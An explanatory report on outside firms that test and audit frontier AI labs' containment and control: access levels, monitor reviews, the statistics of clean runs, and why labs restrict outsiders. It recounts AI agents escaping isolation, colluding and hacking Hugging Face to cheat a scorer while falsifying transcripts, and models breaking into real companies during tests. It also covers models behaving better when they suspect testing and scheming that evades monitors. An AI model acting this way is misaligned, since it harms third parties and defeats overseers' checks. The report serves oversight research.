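# The access problem for outside firms doing AI containment and control work

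## What do outside containment and control firms do, and what can they not reach?

AI containment and AI control both aim to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Most of the work happens inside the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. A small number of outside organizations work on the same problems, including startups, nonprofits and, since September 2026, a large consultancy. They test models for dangerous abilities, attack the labs' monitoring systems to find gaps, investigate incidents, check the labs' own risk reports and build software that monitors AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves). They all struggle to get access, because the systems that most need containing run on the labs' own machines, often before public release, and each lab decides what outsiders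 may see.

### Containment and control

Containment means keeping an AI system within the computers, networks and permissions that its operators have given it. It also covers the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who copies them can run the system elsewhere. For example, a lab might test a model's hacking ability by putting it on machines with no route to the internet and asking it to break into a practice target. Containment holds if the model stays on those machines. In the summer of 2026, containment failed at OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both labs got online from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They were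 trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark when they broke in, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Control means preventing serious harm from an AI system even if it is misaligned and secretly pursues ends its developers did not intend. The nonprofit Redwood Research says it introduced control as a research area. Control protocols are meant to be "robust even when AI models are trying to deceive us", according to its *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*. For example, suppose a lab uses a capable model that it does not fully trust to write code. A weaker model that the lab trusts scores each piece of code for signs of sabotage, and a person reads the most suspicious pieces before anyone runs them.

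Containment requires no assumption about the system's goals, whereas control starts from the working assumption that they are harmful. In practice the two overlap. Limits on an agent's permissions serve both, as does a monitor that detects an agent looking for a way out of its test environment. This is probably why the same outside organizations tend to work on both.

### The outside bodies

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a security startup that tests what models can do in cyberattacks. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named Pattern Labs among the independent labs it had worked with to check key risks.

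Goodfire and Apollo Research are also companies. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model while it computes. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) passes on a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Apollo studies scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not give it, and has begun to sell monitoring software.

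Apollo began under a nonprofit sponsor, but in January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. It argued that a nonprofit would struggle to meet demand for its work at scale, and it raised money from investors. Months later, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) still listed Apollo with METR and Transluce in a group of evaluators that "mostly operate as nonprofits", which is accurate only if Apollo is counted as an exception.

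METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware as a 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities, according to its *Privacy Notice*. It studies whether the developers of the most advanced agents are on track to lose control of them. METR is funded by donations and accepts no funding from AI companies, though it uses a good deal of free model time from them. Redwood Research is a nonprofit in Berkeley. Transluce, which CNBC groups with the nonprofits, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests under a November 2026 agreement, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

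Accenture is a listed consultancy with a worldwide business in helping companies adopt AI. Its specialist AI arm, Faculty, leads its work at Anthropic. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* describes that work as assessing alignment, testing safeguards and red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). Tom's Guide notes that Accenture has also run a joint business group with Anthropic, the lab it assesses, under a partnership announced in December 2025.

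Much of the work these bodies do is called evaluation. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that an evaluator typically gives a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyses the responses for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour. Some evaluators assess a company's safety procedures instead. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very hard to infer much from evaluation results about settings other than the ones tested. This is partly because the science is immature, which more access will not fix, and partly because the settings that matter most are inside the labs, where outsiders seldom get to run tests.

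### Four things outsiders usually lack

Someone who holds a model's weights can run it without supervision, retrain it, remove its refusals, or record its internal activity while it works. Anyone else has to ask the lab for each of these. Inside a lab, the researchers who train the model and the engineers who run it on the company's servers work with the weights. Most other employees do not need to.

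An internal deployment is a lab's use of its own models for its own work. It includes the model, the tasks that staff hand over, the tools and permissions the agents hold, the logs of what they did, the monitors that read those logs, and the conversation among colleagues when something odd turns up. Ordinary staff see some of this by working with the agents, while the security and alignment teams see the logs and the alerts. Outsiders have seen a little of it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from agents working inside them. Conversations among staff are harder for outsiders to see. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that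 none of the assessors OpenAI let in that November could read its internal Slack, where employees message one another.

Testing the public product is a poor substitute. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI found its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran in the production ChatGPT setup. An outside firm with only a ChatGPT account can therefore test only the version least likely to show the behaviour it is looking for.

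Training infrastructure includes the computing clusters, the training code, the data, the simulated tasks a model practises on, the checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) and the records of what engineers changed. The people who see it are the researchers and engineers responsible for the training run. In September 2026 Apollo Research argued that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught problems such as the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo stood to gain from that conclusion, since it was offering to do the deeper assessment itself. The argument still looks right for this case, because the agents were internal and a test at release comes after a lab has already been running its model for its own purposes.

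Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's standard for independent experiments on unreleased models, which is access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. That includes the training code and the company's simulation tools.

Having a model's weights does not make up for lacking the infrastructure. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by retraining it. It ran the experiments itself and asked outsiders to review the method. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says this was because such work needs infrastructure and expertise "not commonly available outside of major AI labs". The outside review did lead OpenAI to change the final procedure.

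The remaining gap is threat intelligence, which is information about attackers, their methods, and incidents or near misses. In a lab this means records of attempted break-ins and of customers misusing the models, and increasingly reports on the lab's own agents. Security staff normally see this information, as do the lawyers and managers who handle an incident. Outsiders mostly learn what a lab chooses to disclose or what comes out in court. ITPro reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who is suing OpenAI, has said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That is a litigant's count, and OpenAI may well dispute it. But if it is even roughly right, a startup that designs its defences around the famous cases is working from a small and probably unrepresentative sample.

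### Levels of access

Labs do not simply admit outsiders or shut them out. The arrangements fall into a rough order, by how much the lab gives away.

1. Public API access. An API is a channel through which a customer's software sends inputs to a model and gets outputs back. This is black-box access: the outsider sees what goes in and what comes out, and nothing more. OpenAI describes models that are public or ready for production as its default offer to outside assessors.

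2. Pre-release API access. The channel is the same, but the lab opens it before launch, usually to a late checkpoint. The list of such tests in Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* runs from GPT-4o in August 2024 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, and takes in models from Anthropic and Meta as well as OpenAI.

3. Access with safeguards removed. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack has not shown whether it could carry one out. Labs therefore sometimes lend testers a "helpful-only" version, one trained to answer any request. For GPT-5, OpenAI had its cybersecurity and biosafety testers try models both with and without the safeguards.

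4. Raw chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. Several organisations read it directly when they tested GPT-5. OpenAI's reason for allowing this was that some scheming, and some sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test), might be visible nowhere else.

5. Non-public documents. For its assessment of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

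6. White-box access, which lets an outsider inspect the weights or the model's internal activity, and in some cases retrain it. Goodfire's researchers are to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models with Goodfire's own platform. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, since the main audience for the findings is OpenAI's own researchers.

7. Employee-like access, close to what the lab's own risk assessment teams have. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal systems on these terms, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

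A higher level of access does not always include the lower ones. A reviewer of confidential documents may never use the model they describe. METR's team at Anthropic has the broadest access on the list, but it cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details after internal approval when the stakes justify it. The terms of an agreement can also provide less access than its label suggests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged employee-like access in September 2026. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements that OpenAI signed in November but judged that they did not meet the pledge.

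By prompting a model, an outside firm can learn about the model but almost nothing about its containment, even if the model is unreleased, with its refusals removed and its reasoning visible. To learn about the network the lab runs the model on, the permissions its agents hold, or whether anyone reads the alerts, the firm needs access to the lab's documents, code or staff.

### Peripheral work

Whether outside work matters is a separate question from how much access it has. One workable test is whether a frontier lab would contain its most capable systems differently without the work. If not, the work is peripheral, though it may still be very useful to somebody else.

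The review METR and Redwood carried out at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026 was clearly not peripheral. Each sent one researcher, and OpenAI let the two see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, The Straits Times reports in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. By OpenAI's account, then, its safeguards are stronger than they would have been without the review, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes or how much they helped, and OpenAI's own staff might eventually have found the same weaknesses.

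Apollo's monitoring software for coding agents is peripheral when the buyer is, for example, a bank monitoring the agents its programmers use. The bank may be much safer for it, but OpenAI and Anthropic would guard their unreleased models in the same way without it. That would change if a lab came to rely on the software to monitor its own internal agents, which is plausible because Apollo Research gives priority to companies at the frontier of agent development or use. The test therefore has to be applied to each piece of work rather than to a whole organisation. Under the November agreements, Apollo is also placing a team of six inside OpenAI to assess whether the lab's safeguards would detect a model that was covertly working against its developers.

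## Which parts of the work cannot be done from outside?

Some containment and control work needs only a customer account, but some requires access to the lab's records and machines. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts testing methods by the access they require. An auditor needs only black-box access to run sets of test questions or attack the model by hand, but needs white-box access for the most efficient automated attacks. A lab can allow those attacks on its own machines without letting anyone copy the weights. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to the code, documentation, training data and internal test results that show how a lab built a model and how it uses it. Anyone judging containment needs this material most.

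### Tasks and the access they need

| Task | Least access that would do | What the outsider still could not judge |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a finished model for dangerous abilities | Black-box access with the safeguards off | How the lab's own agents behave with their own tools and permissions |
| Testing a monitor | Permission to run chosen agent transcripts through the lab's monitor and see what it flags | Whether staff read the alerts and act on them |
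| Judging whether training rewarded bad behaviour | Checkpoints, samples of training data with the rewards given, and records of what engineers changed | Whether the samples are typical of the whole training run |
| Checking network isolation | The current configuration, and permission to test it from inside | Whether the configuration stays the same afterwards |
| Investigating an incident | Full logs of what the agents did and thought, and interviews with staff | Why the behaviour arose, unless the lab adds the training records |

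Outside firms can do some of the work on monitors by themselves. METR has published a prototype test of how well monitors catch agents that pursue side tasks. Such a test helps show which designs work, but finding out whether a particular lab's monitor works requires testing that monitor. METR did this at Anthropic in March 2026. METR is also due to check whether OpenAI's systems recognise dangerous or unexpected behaviour, though the two organisations had not settled the scope by mid-November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

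Network isolation can differ between sets of machines and change from day to day, so somebody has to check it on the machines in use. The same model may be well contained at one site and badly contained at another. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two outside testing partners had run its models in setups that let their activity spread beyond the intended boundaries. This also counts against assuming that outsiders are better at containment than the labs.

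### The case against testing only the final checkpoint

Apollo Research's case against relying on tests just before release, put together with related work, runs as follows:

1. Serious risks can arise during training and internal deployment.
2. How serious they are depends on the lab's procedures as well as on the model.
3. Models increasingly recognise tests, which makes black-box results less reliable.
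4. Therefore tests of the final checkpoint cannot establish that a lab has its systems under control.

The case for the first premise goes back at least to April 2025, when *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argued that labs would use their most advanced systems internally first and might never release some of them. Its main concern was the use of these systems for AI research, where a scheming model could accumulate resources and pass its goals on to the models it helped to build. Almost all the authors worked at Apollo. They acknowledged that outsiders knew very little about how labs used their models internally, and in 2025 a sceptic could fairly call the danger hypothetical.

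An extra week of an outside expert's time is probably worth more on an internal model, which nobody else outside is examining, than on a released one. A better objection today is that scarce outside attention should go to released models because they reach vastly more people, but they also get a great deal of free scrutiny. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that companies often fix problems once the public can see them, and that internal use has no such check.

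The best source for the second premise is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which warns of "abstraction errors", where an auditor examines part of a company correctly but draws a wrong conclusion about the whole. For example, the public chatbot might be well guarded while an internal research model has broader permissions and weaker controls. The lab might switch on a new tool the week after the audit. Or it might secure its public API but leave the servers that store the weights exposed, so that a thief could take the model without the safeguards the auditor examined.

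The blogger mathbabe (2024) argues in *Black box auditing is fine* that auditors don't need to look inside a system. She audits algorithms for a living, and she replies to Casper and colleagues that an auditor decides whether something is going wrong, while the engineers find out why. Instead of inventing test inputs, she uses all the historical data she can get on how a system treated real people. This is persuasive for an algorithm that ranks patients or job applicants, where harms are frequent enough to show up in the data, but less persuasive for containment, where the first failure may be the one that matters. Her method also depends on records that the company hands over, which for a lab's internal agents would be the logs of their work. Her objection therefore weakens the case for access to weights but strengthens the case for access to logs.

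The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that internal teams know their own systems and development processes deeply, and that outside assessors can complement them but not replace them. That is true, and it is consistent with the second premise, which shows only that somebody has to examine the procedures, not that it has to be an outsider. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) gives three further reasons for using outsiders. A lab has little commercial reason to search for misbehaviour that does not hurt the product, nobody else can check what the lab claims about its own private records, and an outside body can spread its expertise across several labs. The first two reasons look sound, but the third applies only if several labs take part.

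The third premise has the most quantitative evidence. Evaluation awareness means that some models do not treat tests and real work alike, so the results of a black-box audit are not guaranteed to be faithful to how a system would behave in practice. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) said that they were. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), published in May with the auditing institute AVERI, describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning text of OpenAI's o3 as it worked. When they removed the passages in which o3 speculated that it was being tested, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

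Outsiders who can read a model's entire chain of thought can still miss most signs of evaluation awareness (the model suspecting or recognizing that it is being tested). When Anthropic examined the internal activity of its model Mythos Preview, it found such signs 6.5% of the time, but the model mentioned being tested only 0.8% of the time. Apollo concludes that evaluators need access to the model's internal activity by default wherever they suspect awareness, as well as raw reasoning, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and versions with fewer safeguards.

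Still, a tester with no way to edit o3's reasoning would have found it misbehaving in about one run in eight. The test understated the problem by nearly half but still revealed it. Instead of seeking deeper access, outside testers could make their tests harder for models to recognise. *Blind deep deployment evals for control and sabotage* proposes making tests more realistic without a closer partnership with the labs. Its author concedes that outside auditors currently have to guess what the internal systems look like, which makes their results less useful to the labs' safety teams. Better guesses would help, and so would a description of the setup from the lab.

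The conclusion is stronger for some risks than for others. Apollo Research's July article covers only scheming. It says a scheming model would get past a final test only if it were good at choosing moments when nobody could catch it and its developers couldn't follow its reasoning. Examining training helps only if earlier checkpoints reveal something that the final one does not, such as a burst of interest in gaming the training process that later training hides. Apollo thinks this is likely but is very uncertain.

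Apollo Research therefore proposes three kinds of assessment. In the lightest, outsiders write tests, and the lab runs them on its own checkpoints and returns the results, so the outsiders need no access to training data. In a data inspection, outsiders examine the training examples, practice tasks and rewards. The inspection matters because a model that schemed during real training and was rewarded for it is more worrying than one that schemes in an artificial test. A process review covers what engineers did when something went wrong. For example, they might notice alarming reasoning and train the model on nicer-looking reasoning. Each fix may be sensible, but after enough rounds the lab has in effect trained the model to look good to anyone who reads its reasoning. No test of the finished model would reveal how many of these fixes the lab had made.

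The strongest objection to all this is that nobody yet knows what to look for. Apollo admits that researchers have not seen a true schemer emerge, so they cannot be sure how to test for one even with perfect access. Reading more records could therefore cost more and still give false reassurance. This is a reason to start with small trials on old training runs, as Apollo suggests, and to be skeptical of any trial that finds no scheming.

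Mowshowitz quotes the four claims that Apollo's team will assess at OpenAI: training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers, strong tests do not bring out subversion, models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. An outside firm with a good pre-release API could make a serious attempt at testing only the claim about strong tests. For the claim about incentives, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will get code, datasets, the ability to query intermediate checkpoints, and the results of reinforcement learning runs, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. The results will include the rewards and any available reasoning text.

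### The Hugging Face incident as a test of the argument

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case for checking these premises. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. On 11 July some of them began attacking Hugging Face, and about 700 eventually took part. The attack seems to have been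 mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring program worked.

About 95% of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend for production. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. METR had published an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, less than two weeks before the experiment began, but no test of that model could have covered the research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI has also said that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training as early as May.

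The incident strongly supports the first premise. It also supports the second, because the outcome depended on broken tasks, failed isolation and OpenAI's decision to switch off GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity filters for the test. Wijk and colleagues think those filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they did not investigate this.

It supports the third premise much less. The agents knew that a program would score them, and they misbehaved anyway. Many put their effort into deceiving the scorer, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified passages. Evaluation awareness in the usual sense would have made the agents look better behaved than they were, but here the test gave them something to cheat at.

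An outside firm might still have seen the beginnings of the behaviour before the incident, because GPT-5.6 Sol took part in it. The firm could have run many GPT-5.6 Sol agents side by side, with the filters off and some impossible tasks among the rest, but it would have needed permission to remove the filters, a lot of computing power and better isolation than OpenAI achieved.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, in an investigation separate from the two nonprofits' review of OpenAI's monitoring that summer. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of that sample, OpenAI provided a much fuller set, and they ended up with about 1,300, all with the raw chain of thought. They also interviewed nine researchers in some depth.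 They say the additional material led them to expand and revise their findings significantly, which is fairly direct evidence that the amount of access affects what investigators find.

The investigators could not query the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and said that its own researchers could not use it either. They could ask for data from OpenAI's infrastructure but not fetch it themselves. The agreement covered seven questions, such as which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would help. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, and it used this right to limit quotations from the agents' reasoning and to withhold some details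 of how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators stated that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they flagged.

So they could establish in some detail what happened, but not why. METR's own standard for such an inquiry includes finding root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An investigator would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the lab's remedies address it. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

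There was also far too much text for three people to read in the time they had, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that had taken part in the attack. They found that it too readily adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Even when a test is perfectly honest, the number of runs limits how low a failure rate it can rule out. Suppose every run of an agent has the same small chance *p* of a serious failure, independent of the other runs. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the tester sees none, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance is 5%, because at any higher failure rate the tester would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly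 3/*n* for small *p*.

An outside firm that runs 2,000 tests without a failure can exclude only failure rates above 3/2,000, or 0.15%. At a rate just under that, the system would fail about 1,500 times if the lab gave it a million tasks. To exclude a rate of 1 in 100,000, the firm would need about 300,000 tests without a failure. If that were the true rate, the firm's 2,000 tests would have about a 2% chance of catching a failure, while the lab could expect ten in a million tasks.

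A lab can reach 300,000 runs in its normal work. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym experiments alone. An outside firm could perhaps pay for 300,000 short exchanges, but many of the transcripts from July ran to millions of tokens (fragments of text a model reads and writes), and 300,000 runs of that length would strain most startups' budgets. The firm would also still be running them in its own imitation of the lab.

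Internal logs can supply enough runs more easily than they can meet the statistical assumptions. The logged tasks have to resemble the ones the lab cares about. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, told NPR that results vary for many more reasons once an evaluation moves from a single model to a system of several agents. The runs also have to be independent. The 700 agents that joined one attack through one message board plainly were not, so counting them as 700 separate trials would badly misstate the evidence. Finally, somebody has to notice the failures. If a monitor catches only half of them, a log showing no failures bounds the true rate at 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*, and the lab needs 600,000 runs to make the same claim. An outsider reading the logs therefore has to know what share of failures the monitor catches.

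### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much access an auditor needs to reach conclusions with a given level of confidence. The costs are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with black-box access to several versions, reasoning text and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
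| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with partial access to model internals, samples of training logs, incident records and staff interviews | Problems in anything the auditor did not sample, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years, with white-box access to all models and authority to examine any system or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
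| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several independent teams, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI in general. They recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies and considered the two higher levels not yet feasible. Several coauthors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain work and influence from such a scheme, although authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

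The scale is useful because it keeps a narrow test from being mistaken for a broad one. An AAL-1 auditor can report finding no evidence that a system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack, but can say very little about the company's internal agents. The Hugging Face investigation does not fit neatly into any level. The investigators had AAL-2 kinds of access, including incident records and staff interviews, but for six days instead of months, and on questions agreed with the lab.

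The cost estimates may also be too low for investigations of agents. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of free model time in those six days. Even without salaries, that is within the range Brundage and colleagues give for an entire AAL-1 audit. A startup allowed to read a lab's logs would still have to pay for the computing needed to analyse them, or accept it from the lab it was assessing.

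## Why do AI companies restrict outsiders?

A lab that lets an outside firm test an unreleased model or read its logs takes on risks. The firm might lose a password, pass a secret to a competitor, expose a customer's data, take up engineers' time, write something that a prosecutor later asks for, or embarrass the lab. Labs talk openly about security and confidentiality but are unlikely to admit that they fear embarrassment, so evidence of that fear has to come from how they behave.

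### Theft of weights and credentials

A lab cannot take its weights back once somebody has copied them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort, begun in April, partly to reduce the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. A lab will be slow to give a startup access while it is reducing its own staff's access.

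Most outside testers hold an API key, not the model's weights. They can query the model until the lab cancels the key. Someone who steals the key can use the model until the theft is noticed, which is still serious if the model is unreleased or has no safeguards.

On 31 August 2026, METR (2026) published an account of two of its own security failures. In March, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud server through an app that should have required a Google login. A flaw in the app silently disabled the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server, took a key to METR's account for public models and used it for three weeks. The stolen usage was worth about $600,000, although the developer had given METR the credits for free. The researcher had no access to non-public models, and METR found no sign that the attacker had obtained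 any other key.

A loss of nearly $29,000 a day was easier to miss because METR's legitimate use is also very heavy and METR was not paying for the credits. Nobody could set a spending limit on the key. METR has since added spending alerts where it can.

The failure in May came closer to the material that labs care about. Hackers mounted a sustained campaign against METR's public systems and staff, apparently for money and possibly to gain access to frontier models. At the time, METR had accidentally left open a way to query a database of unpublished evaluation results. The database was supposed to cover only non-sensitive models, but it also contained some sensitive output, a category that includes output from private models and hidden chains of thought. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had probed the same service in passing, but METR saw no sign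 that they had discovered the flaw or read anything non-public. METR does not say how long the exposure lasted, but admits that it took the service down early in the attack and restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw.

In February, METR (2026) described good security controls, including phishing-resistant logins, restrictions on which devices staff could use, a list of permitted programs, and a platform that shows researchers transcripts only from models they have permission to see. The March theft bypassed most of these controls because the researcher was using a personal server. So a lab is right to worry about a partner's security even when the partner has a sensible policy. It is safer for the outsider to work on the lab's equipment, as METR's six employees at Anthropic now do.

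### Trade secrets

METR puts information about model architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents in its most sensitive category. A competitor would want nearly all of it. Outside firms also tend to work for several labs at once, which is part of their value but means that a careless remark could reveal one lab's plans to another. METR has assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and Irregular has tested models from the same four companies.

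Assessors have ways to address companies' concerns about confidentiality. Under the policy that METR (2026) described in February, only the researchers directly involved may know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by a codename. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence it published. But a company that can remove secrets can also remove embarrassing findings, and readers cannot easily tell which it has done. It helps if the assessor states whether the cuts affected its conclusions, but it can do so only if the contract allows it.

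Trade secrets are a strong reason to restrict access to training methods, but a weaker reason to restrict access to containment. Knowing how quickly a lab's staff respond to an alert would do little to help a competitor build a better model. It might help an attacker a lot, so the lab would still want the assessor to keep it confidential.

### Customer privacy

Customers who send labs their code, contracts and medical questions have not agreed to let a startup read them. This is a good reason to withhold records of how people use the public products, including records of misuse. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the logs of a lab's internal agents, which mostly record the lab's own work.

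Incident records are also difficult to share because they can contain victims' data. In one of the break-ins described below, a Claude model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript and withheld the others to protect the organisations affected. Yet Anthropic was also discussing a review that would give METR access to all the transcripts, so it did not treat privacy as an obstacle to showing them to an assessor under agreed terms.

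### Staff time

Lab staff have to set up an outsider's access, answer questions and check the draft report. They have the least time just before a release, when outside tests usually happen. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations or more and return the results.

Some of the time a lab spends on outsiders is a result of the restrictions themselves. The Hugging Face investigators had to ask OpenAI for data. An assessor with its own login would take up less of the lab's time after the first week or two.

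Vetting a small partner also takes much of the same work as vetting a large one, which encourages labs to keep a few partners for a long time. OpenAI has praised "sustained relationships built on trusted access" as good for the whole field. These relationships probably are good for the field, but they make it harder for a startup to get its first contract.

### The tests run with Irregular

The incidents that most damaged confidence in outside testers happened in 2026, when models from four labs reached the real internet during capture-the-flag exercises and broke into real organisations. In these exercises, the tester hides a piece of information in a simulated network and tells the model to break in and find it. Irregular, which had tested models for the major labs before, built the environments.

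Meta confirmed its case on 5 August. Its spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). The error gave one of Meta's Muse Spark models internet access, and the model exploited a security flaw in another company's systems. Irregular had notified Meta of the breach, and Meta promised a full retrospective. The Information reported that the model also altered the victim's internal environment, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*.

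Google's case dates from May, but Google confirmed it only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported it. A Gemini model was looking for a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one, and it guessed a password to the real company's service. In other runs it searched for the name online, found two other companies' credentials in public repositories and used them to get in (Hindustan Times, *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*). Google also attributed the internet access to Irregular's misconfiguration. It said it did not regard the incidents as misalignment because Gemini had stopped in all three cases once it identified the systems as real (Engadget, *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*).

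Anthropic took more of the blame. It had found three incidents, the earliest from April, and attributed them to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular about internet access. Anthropic said that neither side had known the connection was open, and that both could have checked the environment and read the logs more carefully. It said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. OpenAI disclosed a similar break-in on 4 August and, like Meta, described a misconfigured test environment.

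Irregular acknowledges that its engineers didn't notice that their fictional company's name matched a real domain, and that internet access was unintentionally available. It says it fixed the fault before Anthropic's announcement on 30 July. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that Irregular told all the affected labs in late July and regards the Google case as the same problem.

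These accounts do not fully agree. Irregular traces the issue to "a single evaluation scenario", but Anthropic says its three incidents involved three different scenarios. In one incident, the model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. An open internet connection could explain all three incidents, but the name clash explains only one.

The parties also disagree about the models. Irregular thinks the name-clash incident shows nothing notable about any particular model's behaviour, because the real site was easy to exploit and the models thought it was part of the test. Anthropic initially said something similar, but by 31 August it was also blaming the models for motivated reasoning and for being willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The evidence favours Anthropic's later view. Its Opus 4.7 attacked the company with the matching name in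 four runs, and in each one the model recognised at some point that the system was real but did not stop for that reason. Google says that Gemini did stop and that the break-ins did no harm, but Google is the only source for both claims.

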